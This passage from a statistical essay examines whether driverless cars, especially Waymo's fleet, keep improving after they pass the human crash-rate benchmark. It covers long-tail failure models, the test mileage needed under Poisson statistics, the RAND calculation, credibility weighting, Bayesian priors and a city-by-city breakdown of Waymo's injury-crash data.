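With the paper's own exponent, the hundredfold example needs 14 million times as much data instead of 10²⁰ times, which is still far more than a fleet could collect by driving. But the threefold gain that brings the example system to the human level needs only about 50 times as much data, which a growing fleet could supply. The error in the exponent therefore matters most for the modest claim that a system will pass the average driver. The correction doesn't change Mobileye's broader point that simply adding data brings diminishing returns.

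The table is only an illustration, because these exponents apply to a model's loss in predicting text, and only to the part of that loss above the constant. Crash rates may fall faster or slower.

### Lessons that cover many rare cases

Koopman's formula can allow for generalisation if situations that share a fix count as one. Suppose the 100,000 kinds of surprise fall into 1,000 groups of 100, and learning one member of a group teaches the system the rest. Each group then arises once per billion miles, and a billion miles of testing removes 63% of the failures instead of 1%. With groups of 1,000, there are only 100 groups, as in the 100-kind case, and the same testing removes nearly all the failures. How widely the system generalises can therefore matter as much as the number of miles.

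There is some evidence that lessons carry over to unfamiliar situations. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a test on two kinds of scene kept out of the training data. One involved steering round an obstacle at highway speed. Models trained on little data planned poor paths, but with more data, a model could handle the scene by combining two skills it had learned separately, driving fast and steering round obstacles at low speed.

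Networks built on language models might do better still, because they have general knowledge that no driving recording contains. The system in *SteerVLA* (2026), which uses a language model's reasoning to guide the controls, beat the previous best by 4.77 points on a standard simulated driving test and by 8.04 points on 11 rare scenarios within it. One would expect a larger gain on the rare scenarios if the reasoning helps with unfamiliar situations.

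*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) tested six existing models on rare scenes without further training, and the results are less encouraging. The best model that reasons in language averaged 4.69, against 3.52 for the best of the others. But another reasoning model scored only 3.13, and scores between 3 and 5 correspond to mistakes such as driving at the wrong speed or ignoring an instruction. The models do generalise, but they fall well short of what driving without a human would need.

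A network can also learn the wrong pattern from its training data. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. Koopman warns that retraining on a known failure does not always fix it, particularly in end-to-end systems.

### Producing rare cases on demand

A simulator can generate in an afternoon a scene that a fleet might not encounter for years. Waymo has shown its simulator generating a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture and a drive out of a fire. *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes a way to turn ordinary single-camera videos of rare events into training data for cars with several cameras. Training on this data made a driving model more robust in closed-loop tests.

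Mobileye sells a solution to the problem it describes. According to its *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), a tool called Meteor looks for recurring failures. One hypothesis might be that the network overlooks small, low-contrast objects on the road. Meteor tests this by searching millions of hours of recordings for similar scenes. A second tool, Genario, generates variations with different objects, weather and light. The method is sensible and directly targets the *p* in the formula, but the announcement gives no figures for how much it reduces failures.

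Koopman noted in a 2018 talk that simulation tests only what somebody has thought of. Generative models loosen this limit because they can combine familiar things in new ways, but he expects them to help, not to be enough. Mobileye says that Meteor does not pursue "black swan" events, which are combinations so rare that they are essentially unrepeatable.

Suppose a simulator can reproduce situations that account for 80% of the failure rate in the model's 100,000-kind case, and engineers fix all of them. The system then goes 5 million miles between failures instead of 1 million, but the remaining 20% of the failure rate falls as slowly as before.

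### Stopping and asking for help

A car does not have to understand every situation if it can detect that something is wrong and stop safely. Unlike a fix made after a failure, this can work the first time a situation arises. If a system recognised 90% of unfamiliar situations and stopped safely whenever it recognised one, its failure rate across all unfamiliar situations would drop tenfold, whether there were 100 kinds or 100,000.

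Recognising a rare situation is hard because machine learning tends to be overconfident in situations its training did not cover. *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025) mentions that cars from two robotaxi companies have driven into freshly poured concrete. The car also has to respond safely. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian was carrying out a manoeuvre meant to make the scene safer after a collision. Even a stopped car can be a hazard if it blocks an ambulance.

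Once the car has stopped, or cannot determine with confidence how to proceed, it can request help from a human agent in a remote centre. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of these agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week. That is one agent for about 43 cars, and roughly 340 miles driven by the fleet for each hour an agent was on duty.

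According to Koopman's *Edge Cases* essay, the car must recognize when to ask for help, and the agent must understand the scene, including what happened before the request, and have the time and controls to resolve it. Agents will sometimes make mistakes that the car cannot catch, such as misreading a traffic light, so companies need to train and monitor them.

Time is the tightest of these constraints. Koopman thinks that someone who must suddenly take over in a chaotic scene may need 45 seconds or a minute, rather than the 10 seconds people often assume. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 130 metres in 10 seconds. Remote help therefore suits problems that can wait, such as a closed road, but is useless when a child runs into the street. In *Value of the Long Tail*, Wentworth gives reaction time as a reason why one person can't easily oversee many cars.

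A fleet also needs spare staff for events such as power cuts, when many cars may request help at once. The surge is larger with more cautious systems, because they request help more readily.

Outsiders know little about how much driverless fleets depend on this help. Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, and none disclosed how often its remote staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). All seven said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, a claim that Markey's office (2026) doubts because of a federal investigation into a Waymo incident.

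A driverless crash rate therefore measures the software and the remote staff together. That is the right measure for a passenger or a regulator, but it doesn't show how many rare situations the staff still handle, which matters for forecasting how the software will improve. Koopman expects robotaxis to need remote staff through this decade and probably the next.

### Where the tail lies relative to the human benchmark

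Human drivers also face a long tail of rare situations. Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog standing on its hind legs in the middle. He slowed down because this looked odd, then realized the dog was straining against a cable leash he couldn't see. If he had driven between them, he would have caught the leash and dragged the dog, and perhaps its owner. No driving lesson covers this, but people often have enough common sense to handle such situations.

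As one of Brooks's readers argued, a system without that common sense can still pass the human benchmark by avoiding common mistakes. It can do worse than people in rare situations as long as its total failure rate, including those situations, is lower than theirs.

The table shows two invented systems that both start at 12 crashes per million miles. In both, each common kind of failure arises once per 10 million miles and each rare kind once per 100 billion. The systems differ only in the share of those 12 crashes that comes from rare kinds.

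| Miles driven | 11 from common kinds, 1 from rare kinds | 7 from common kinds, 5 from rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 10 million | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| 20 million | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| 50 million | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| 1 billion | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Both systems improve quickly at first and then almost stop. The system with 1 crash per million miles from rare situations passes the human benchmark of 4 after about 13 million miles and levels off at a quarter of that benchmark. The system with 5 would need about 22 billion miles to reach 4. So the long tail undermines the inference that improvement will continue past the human average only if rare situations begin to cause most of the crashes while the system's crash rate is still above the benchmark. If this happens after the rate has fallen below the benchmark, the system has already passed the average driver, and the tail limits only how much better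 it gets.

Waymo's record settles this for one service. A fleet's total rate of injury crashes includes those from rare situations, so if the total is below the human benchmark, the part from rare situations must be too. This holds for the roads and period the record covers, with remote staff helping.

For a system that is still above the benchmark, the developer's failure log is more informative than the curve. Hutter notes that his formula also appears in work on estimating how likely a biologist is to discover a new species. If many species in a sample appear only once, many others are probably still missing. The same reasoning applies to failures recorded with one version of the software. The share of logged failures that are the only one of their kind is a rough estimate of the share of the failure rate that comes from kinds not in the log.

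Suppose a system has 6 crashes per million miles and a log of 200 failures. If 150 of those failures are one of a kind, about three quarters of the crash rate, or 4.5 per million miles, comes from situations that nobody has seen yet. Fixing every known problem would then leave the system above the benchmark of 4. If only 40 are one of a kind, the unseen part is about 1.2, and the system can get below the benchmark through fixes to known problems. The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide failures into kinds. Two failures should count as the same kind if one fix would prevent both. An outsider could reasonably ask a developer for the number of one-of-a-kind failures.

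Whether a system outperforms the average human driver can depend on the type of crash. If rare situations caused 1 injury crash per million miles, that would be well below the human rate of 3.77 in Waymo's areas. But if a third of those crashes were serious, the system would have about 0.33 serious crashes per million miles, which is worse than the human rate of 0.21.

The answer can also change when the operating domain grows. Driving more miles on the same roads produces more rare events without raising the rate per mile, but a new city can add new situations, such as ice or unfamiliar local driving habits. A system whose rate of rare failures was below the human benchmark in Phoenix might exceed that benchmark in a city with snow.

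## Working out how many miles a test needs

If moving to a snowy city raised a system's crash rate back above the human benchmark, it might take years of crash data to detect the change, because serious crashes are rare.

### What a small number of crashes can show

The usual model for counts of rare events is the Poisson distribution. If a system has *λ* crashes per million miles and drives *n* million miles, the expected number of crashes is *λn*, and the probability of exactly *k* crashes is

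P(*k*) = e^(−*λn*) × (*λn*)^*k* / *k*!

A fleet that crashes at the illustrative human rate of 4 per million miles has a 9% chance of having one crash or none in its first million miles, so a single crash over that distance is only modest evidence that a system beats human drivers.

With *k* = 0 the formula reduces to e^(−*λn*), which is 5% when *λn* is about 3. If a fleet's true crash rate were higher than about 3/*n*, it would have less than a 5% chance of driving *n* miles without a crash. So after *n* crash-free miles, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

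Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet needs to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that its rate is lower. Tesla's driverless total was roughly 2 million miles at the end of September 2026. Even with no serious-injury crashes over that distance, the true rate could still be up to 1.5 per million miles, or seven times the human rate.

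When a test records at least one crash, the same model gives a confidence interval, which is the range of expected crash counts consistent with the number observed. Waymo uses this method, known as the exact Poisson method, for the error bars on its crash rates.

| Crashes counted | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
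| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 |

Dividing both ends by the miles driven gives the interval for the crash rate. (The top row has 3.7 instead of 3 because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end.) The relative precision depends on the number of crashes, not the number of miles driven. With 3 crashes, the top of the interval is 14 times the bottom.

The Poisson model assumes that the crash rate stays constant and that crashes are independent. Neither is quite true of a fleet whose cars all run the same software, since one fault or power cut can cause several crashes together. This clustering makes crash counts vary more than the model predicts. If their variance is twice the Poisson value, detecting a given difference between two rates takes about twice as many miles.

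### The RAND calculation

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If *F* is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than *F*, this chance must be 5%, so

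*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*)

With *F* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, *n* comes to 275 million miles. The rule of three gives the same answer.

That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)² is 96, and at the human rate 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. If a system's true death rate is 20% lower than the human rate, a test needs 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing that the system is better. Raising that chance, called the test's power, to the conventional 80% takes 11 billion miles.

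| To show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, when it is truly 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the system is only 5% safer than people, the number of miles needed for a test based on deaths rises to 215 billion. A system that has only just passed average human performance is therefore the hardest to tell apart from an average driver.

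Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety". Aerospace engineers had made similar arguments almost 25 years earlier, and Peter Ladkin complained on the System Safety mailing list that their RAND paper didn't mention them. Schneier was still citing the paper in December 2025, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, and one of his readers replied that a billion miles was "such an easily-reached goal that it's laughable".

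Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour, which would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, the shortest distance considered here. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would cover that distance in 16 months, but it would still need more than 50 years to cover 11 billion miles and about a thousand years to cover 215 billion.

Large differences are much easier to detect. For a system with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, an exact Poisson calculation gives about 580 million miles for 80% power, or less than three years at Waymo's pace. (RAND's formula gives 177 million, which is too low, because even a record with no deaths needs 275 million. Its approximation fails when the expected number of deaths is small.) RAND's pessimism is therefore still justified for systems slightly safer than people, but not for those that are far safer.

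Kalra and Paddock also warned that the human rate is uncertain and changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Random error in the human rate matters little because people drive so much. When Waymo varied the number of human miles in one of its comparisons, the confidence interval hardly changed beyond 100 million miles. The more important errors come from unreported crashes and differences between the roads being compared, and adding more miles doesn't reduce them.

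### Detecting an improvement between two versions

To check that a system keeps improving after the crossing point, an analyst has to compare it with its own earlier versions. Suppose the old version has a crash rate of *λ*₁, the new one has *λ*₂, and each drives *n* million miles. The expected difference between their crash counts is *n*(*λ*₁ − *λ*₂), and the typical random scatter in that difference is √(*n*(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂)). For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the difference has to be 2.8 times the scatter (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). Solving for *n* gives

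*n* = 2.8² × (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂) / (*λ*₁ − *λ*₂)²

Waymo's rate for crashes with any injury is 0.67 per million miles. To test whether a new version halves that rate to 0.335, the company would have to drive the old and new versions about 70 million miles each, in which the old one would have about 47 injury crashes and the new one about 24. The rate for serious-injury or fatal crashes is only about 0.01 per million miles, so detecting a halving would take 4.7 billion miles for each version.

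For any halving, the formula simplifies to about 47/*λ*₁. Each successive halving therefore takes twice as many miles to detect as the one before.

| Old rate | New rate | Miles for each version | Time for each version at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 million | 3 weeks |
| 2 | 1 | 24 million | 6 weeks |
| 1 | 0.5 | 47 million | 12 weeks |
| 0.67 | 0.335 | 70 million | 18 weeks |
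| 0.25 | 0.125 | 188 million | 47 weeks |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 4.7 billion | 23 years |

Splitting the fleet between the two versions gives both the same weather and traffic, but it doesn't reduce the total miles needed. A long record for the old version helps more. If analysts knew its injury rate exactly, the new version would need about 39 million miles instead of 70 million.

Few releases halve the crash rate. In the running example, each round of development removes a tenth of the crashes. Detecting a reduction that small takes about 32 times as many miles as detecting a halving, so even at the human level of 4, each version would need about 370 million miles. No company keeps its software unchanged long enough to drive that far. The only practical comparison is between versions six or seven rounds apart, when the gains add up to about a halving. Crash records can therefore show improvement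 over a year or two, but hardly ever from one release to the next.

This also limits what can be inferred from a flat record. Even with 70 million miles for each version, a significance test would miss one in five true halvings. With 20 million miles each, it would miss most of them. An analyst who finds no significant gain between two versions should check how large a gain the test could have detected before concluding that progress has stopped.

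### Why old miles lose value

Most of the miles a fleet has ever driven were driven by software that no longer runs, often in a different mix of places, so adding them all up may not give a valid test of the current system. In the mailing-list discussion that Ladkin joined, Koopman listed this first among the weaknesses of the RAND approach. He said that every software update, perhaps weekly, potentially invalidates earlier experience, and so does every change in the environment.

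Throwing away all the old miles would be too strict, since most updates leave most of the driving unchanged. Insurers have a long-established method for deciding how much weight to give a limited record, and Jang's insurance-pricing paper of June 2026 applies it to Waymo. The method blends a city's own crash rate with the average for all cities:

estimate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × average rate

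The credibility weight *Z* runs from 0 to 1 and equals *w*/(*w* + *K*), where *w* is the miles driven in the city. *K* is large if crash rates vary a lot within each city over time and small if they mainly differ between cities.

Jang used data on 648 crashes over an estimated 116 million driverless miles between June 2025 and April 2026. The crash rates are high because federal reports include very minor contact.

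| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Own rate | Credibility weight | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The weights imply a *K* of about 56 million miles, so a city would need that much driving before its own record counted for half of the estimate. This requirement is surprisingly strict, because if Phoenix had a constant crash rate, 134 crashes would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 17%, and its own record should get nearly all the weight. The weights are low because Jang estimated the variation within each city by comparing quarters and software versions, and the rates varied far more than expected under the Poisson model. On these figures, a city's rate in one period is a poor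 predictor of its rate in the next.

Some of that instability probably comes from the mileage estimates. Jang had to divide Waymo's total among the cities according to their shares of all miles to date, which gives too few recent miles to a city where the service is new and growing fast. Austin is the clearest case. The paper allots it 7.3 million miles for 11 months, but the paper's shares and Waymo's later totals imply that the fleet drove about 10 million there in the first half of 2026 alone. Austin's crash rate in the table is therefore likely to be too high, and its weight too low. The general point still holds, but I would not treat 56 million miles as a fixed figure.

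The paper supports much weaker conclusions about software, because the federal reports contain only three version labels for the whole period and one of them covers about 99% of the crashes. Waymo also doesn't publish miles for each release, so outsiders can't make the two-version comparison. For Miami, a city with no record, Jang's 95% range runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a factor of about 250.

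### Counting milder events

Milder events happen more often, so a test needs fewer miles to measure their rate. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that 6.1 million miles with safety drivers were enough to detect moderate-to-large differences in the two mildest of four severity classes. The same reasoning applies to near misses, such as hard braking to avoid a cyclist.

Estimating serious crashes from milder ones works only if the two rise and fall in proportion. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 18 injury crashes for every serious one. Waymo's published rates imply about 60, though that figure is based on very few serious crashes. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would therefore have given an estimate of serious crashes more than three times too high. The estimate could just as easily be too low for a system that rarely scrapes a bumper but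 sometimes fails to detect a pedestrian when driving fast.

The 2020 paper also counts simulated crashes. When a safety driver took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened otherwise and added any resulting collision to the record. This captures crashes that the takeover may have prevented, but it depends on a model of how the car and everyone around it would have behaved in the next few seconds. The paper records no actual or simulated crashes in which the car left the road, hit a fixed object or rolled over, which together account for 27% of American road deaths. By the rule of three, the true rate of such crashes could still be as high as about 0.5 per million miles.

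### Concentrating tests on dangerous scenes

Most miles are uneventful, so a simulator can skip them. *From the Lab to the Street* (2017) describes how to do this and still estimate the real crash rate, using a technique called importance sampling. Researchers model how human drivers behave, make dangerous behaviour more common in the simulation, and count the crashes. They then convert the result to a rate for everyday driving by weighting each crash by the scene's real frequency divided by its frequency in the simulation.

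Suppose a car cuts in sharply once every 10,000 miles, and the system crashes in one of every 1,000 cut-ins. That makes 0.1 crashes per million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about a billion miles to have 100 such crashes. A simulator can run 100,000 cut-ins and get 100 crashes with the same statistical precision.

The saving depends on knowing how often an encounter happens on real roads. If sharp cut-ins actually happen once every 5,000 miles, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, and running more simulations won't reveal the mistake. The 2017 paper mentions a data set representing 213,309 miles of driving. By the rule of three, a kind of encounter that happens once in 70,000 miles could be missing from it, and those in the long tail are much rarer. The paper also notes that the worst case for one vehicle may not be the worst case for another.

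Liu and colleagues used a test of this kind on Autoware, an open-source driving system. They estimated that it crashes about 1,000 times as often as an average human driver, whose rate they put at 3 crashes per million miles. A twofold error in the simulator would hardly affect that conclusion, but for a system close to the human rate, it could change whether the system appears better or worse than the average driver.

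Concentrated tests are also useful for checking updates. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) describes a method that ranks simulated tests by how critical they are and reruns only the top of the list. The full set of 224 tests took 59 hours. For two updates to adaptive cruise control, cautious settings saved time and still caught every failure, but the method missed more failures for three updates to lane keeping. It assumes that the most revealing tests before an update will still be the most revealing afterwards, and a retrained network can fail in new situations.

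### Starting from prior evidence

Bayesian methods combine road miles with what an assessor already has reason to believe. The usual version requires a complete probability distribution over all possible crash rates, which few people have grounds to specify. Zhao and colleagues warn that when the road record contains no deaths, the details an assessor invents to complete the distribution can largely determine the answer.

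Their alternative asks for much less. The assessor states a probability *θ* that the system has met a very strict goal, for instance a death rate *ε* that is a hundredth of the human rate *p*. The method then finds the least favourable distribution consistent with that belief. In the case without deaths, this puts probability *θ* exactly at *ε* and all the rest just above *p*. Each mile without a death shifts the odds towards the safer possibility, and reaching 95% confidence that the system is at least as safe as people takes

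*n* = ln(19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*) / (*p* − *ε*)

An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million miles, one who starts at 50% needs 273 million, and one who starts at 90% needs 69 million. The 50% figure is almost the same as RAND's. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no miles, because they are already confident enough in the conclusion.

The method moves some of the burden of proof from road testing to the evidence behind *θ*. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple backup system, separate from the neural networks, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A trend in past failures could also provide it, but only if similar forecasts had proved reliable at the very high confidence levels involved, which researchers have rarely checked.

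If an assessor starts with a strong belief in near-perfect safety, deaths also greatly increase the miles needed. Suppose 43 people die, about the number expected over RAND's 5 billion miles if the system is 20% safer than human drivers. An assessor who was 90% confident beforehand would need 79 billion miles to support the claim that the system is 20% safer, because the least favourable distribution places that 90% on a system so safe that 43 deaths are almost impossible.

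The same approach can be used to work out how many more miles are needed after a software update or a move to a new city. Suppose a version has driven the 69 million miles without a death, and the company then replaces it. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death, or about five weeks of driving for a fleet of Waymo's size. At 80%, it needs 170 million miles, or ten months of driving. That is more than the original version needed, because the assessor began 90% sure that the original met the strict goal but is only 80% sure that the new version is no worse than the original.

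## Checking whether gains continued after the crossing: Waymo

Waymo is the best test of whether a system keeps improving after it passes the human level, because it has driven hundreds of millions of driverless miles and publishes its mileage. Its crash rate was already below the human benchmark in its first comparison, so its whole published record comes from after the crossing.

### The published record

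*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, was that first comparison and covered 7.1 million miles to October 2023. Each later report covers all the earlier miles plus new ones.

| Data through | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer serious-injury or fatal crashes |
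|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 | 0.41 | 2.80 | 85% | – | – |
| June 2024 | 21 | – | – | 73% | 84% | – |
| December 2024 (Phoenix and San Francisco) | 44 | 0.81 | 4.30 | 81% | 83% | – |
| January 2025 | 56.7 | – | – | significantly fewer | significantly fewer | significantly fewer |
| June 2025 | 96 | – | – | 80% | 79% | – |
| September 2025 | 127.2 | 0.74 | 3.97 | 81% | 82% | 90% |
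| December 2025 | 170.7 | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% | 83% | 92% |
| March 2026 | 220.6 | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% | 82% | 94% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 82% | 95% |

The figures for 2024 and June 2025 come from the newsletter Understanding AI. The January 2025 row comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, and the other later figures come from Waymo.

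The reduction in injury crashes has stayed between 80% and 82% since the end of 2024, and the reduction in airbag crashes has always been close to 82%. Only the reduction in serious-injury crashes has grown steadily. The published rates imply that the total number of these crashes stayed at three across the last four reports, so the percentage rose because the fleet drove another 144 million miles without another one.

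The first row is based on about three injury crashes. According to Jang, the journal version of that paper gives a reduction of 80% instead of 85%, and one more crash would explain the difference.

Changes in method also affect the early rows. In October 2024, Waymo began counting crashes in which someone reported an injury of unknown severity, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). This and two other corrections added six injury crashes to its earlier record. Waymo also began weighting the human benchmark by where its cars drive, which raised it by 29%. The June 2024 report had about 17 injury crashes, so the added crashes and the higher benchmark roughly cancel out, and the rise from 73% to 81% later that year looks like a real improvement.

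### Subtracting the older miles

Every row in the table is a lifetime average, which responds slowly to recent improvement. Subtracting one report from a later one gives the crash rate for the miles in between.

Multiplying a city's published crash rate by its mileage and rounding to the nearest whole number gives the number of crashes. Phoenix, for example, had 0.56 injury crashes per million miles over 92.1 million miles to June 2026, or 52 crashes. The figures in the December 2025 report give 40 crashes over 68.6 million miles. Subtracting these leaves 12 injury crashes over 23.5 million miles for Waymo's cars in Phoenix in the first half of 2026. The same calculation works for the other three cities that appear in both reports.

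| City | Injury rate through December 2025 | New miles, January to June 2026 (millions) | New injury crashes | Injury rate in the new miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 29.2 | 24 | 0.82 |
| San Francisco | 0.77 | 28.9 | 14 | 0.48 |
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 23.5 | 12 | 0.51 |
| Austin | 0.65 | 10.3 | 4 | 0.39 |
| All four | 0.71 | 92.0 | 54 | 0.59 |

The injury rate fell in all four cities, and the combined rate fell by 18%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 40% fall to a 13% rise, so the data are also consistent with no change. Los Angeles has the highest injury rate, so its growing share of the miles pushes up the combined rate. Adjusting for this gives a fall of 22%, with an interval from a 43% fall to a 9% rise.

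Collecting enough data to settle the question will take years. By the formula for comparing two versions of a system, a test with 80% power to detect an 18% fall from 0.71 needs about 630 million miles in each period. At 4 million miles a week, each period would last about three years.

The other two outcomes do not add much support.

| Outcome | Crashes through December 2025 | Crashes, January to June 2026 | Rate before | Rate in the new miles | 95% interval for the change |
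|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 122 | 54 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 40% fall to 13% rise |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 48 | 30 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 26% fall to 83% rise |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | too few crashes |

Airbag crashes were about as frequent in the newer miles as in the older ones, and if anything slightly more frequent. All three serious-injury crashes happened in the older miles, but there would be a 27% chance of that even if the true rate had not changed. The recent count of zero may also rise, because Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication.

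The subtraction could make the recent record look worse than it was. If Waymo reclassified a few older crashes as injury crashes between the two reports, the subtraction would count them as new.

### Phoenix and San Francisco since 2024

The flat 82% partly reflects a change in the mix of cities. Los Angeles had about a tenth of Waymo's driverless miles at the end of 2024 and a quarter by June 2026. The reduction in injury crashes there is only 65%, so the city's growing share of miles pulls down the average. Restricting the comparison to Phoenix and San Francisco removes this effect.

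| Period | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Injury rate | Fewer injury crashes than human drivers | Airbag crashes | Airbag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2024 | 44.2 | 36 | 0.81 | 81% | 13 | 0.29 |
| 2025 | 77.9 | 45 | 0.58 | 87% | 23 | 0.30 |
| January to June 2026 | 52.4 | 26 | 0.50 | 87% | 18 | 0.34 |

In these two areas, the injury rate after 2024 was a third lower than before, with an interval running from a 55% fall to almost no change. This is the best sign in the public data that Waymo kept improving after it passed human drivers. It is less convincing because it is one of several comparisons someone could choose after seeing the numbers, and because airbag crashes did not also fall.

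Most of the gain also seems to have come early. After the October 2024 corrections, Waymo's first 21 million miles had about 23 injury crashes, or 1.1 per million miles. That leaves about 13 in the next 23 million miles, or 0.6 per million, close to the 2025 rate. But the rate was also low over the first 7.1 million miles. So the rate seems to have been unusually high in early 2024, then dropped and has since fallen slowly or not at all, rather than declining smoothly throughout.

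Liability claims are a second measure of the early period, and they should respond more to better software because they mostly concern Waymo's own mistakes. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers over the first 3.8 million miles. The later study, of 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer. The earlier figure probably rests on about three claims, and neither study covers the period after July 2024.

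### Whether harder roads hide the gains

If a fleet moves onto more dangerous streets, its driving could improve every month while its crash rate stays level. Waymo (2026) suggests something like this, describing its steady results as "consistency" while the company added airport trips, joined its Bay Area zones into one and gathered enough miles in Atlanta for a comparison.

Waymo's own benchmark, however, suggests that its mix of streets became less dangerous. The human crash rate for that mix fell from 3.97 injury crashes per million miles in September 2025 to 3.77 in June 2026. In San Francisco it fell from 7.91 to 6.71, probably because the service spread into the quieter suburbs.

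The effect is larger in the new miles alone. Subtracting the expected human crashes in the same way gives a benchmark of about 3.3 for the first half of 2026 in the four cities, down 16% from 3.9 for the earlier miles. Waymo's own rate fell only slightly more, by 18%. On this calculation, Waymo's rate was 82% below the human benchmark in both periods, and easier streets could explain almost all of the apparent improvement.

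This result may be unreliable, because Phoenix's benchmark for the new miles works out at 2.3 in the first quarter and 1.4 in the second, a larger drop than a change of neighbourhoods would normally cause. Waymo may have revised the human data between reports. If June's benchmark for each city applied to all the miles driven there, the reduction would have risen from 80% to 84%. The relative gain could be anywhere from zero to modest.

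The benchmark adjusts only for location, so driving at later hours, in worse weather or at confusing airport kerbs could still hide a gain. There is no published evidence of how much.

Atlanta is a cleaner test of whether the system does worse in new places. In its first 8.6 million miles there, Waymo had about 7 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 55. That 87% reduction is in line with recent results in Waymo's oldest cities, so what the software learned elsewhere evidently carried over.

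### The floor set by other drivers

Some crashes happen to a car no matter how well it drives. If those now make up most of Waymo's recorded crashes, better software can't lower the total much. The breakdown by crash type for the 271.3 million miles makes this plausible.

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
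| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes account for about a sixth of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but nearly half of Waymo's. Because one vehicle hits another in each of these crashes, a driver who never rear-ended anyone but was rear-ended as often as usual would have about half the normal number. Waymo's 48% reduction in these crashes almost exactly matches that.

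Jang's comparison of crash types supports this reading. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars from all companies hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another driver hit them from behind. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. Excluding Waymo, the ratio for driverless cars was about one to seven, although that estimate is very uncertain.

Airbag crashes fit the same pattern. Of the 80 in Waymo's record, 34 were front-to-rear, 19 followed an earlier collision and 9 were head-on. If Waymo eliminated every crash outside these three types, its airbag rate would fall only from 0.29 to 0.23. In most of the 80, the airbag inflated only in someone else's vehicle. In Los Angeles, no airbag inflated in a Waymo car over 67 million miles, while the benchmark predicts about 67 crashes in which one would.

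For *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, Understanding AI also read the individual reports on 38 crashes between July 2024 and February 2025 that involved an injury or a deployed airbag, and judged who was at fault. Only one was clearly Waymo's fault. Its car hit a plastic crate and pushed it into the path of a scooter. Three others, in which a driver turned left across the Waymo's path, were hard to judge.

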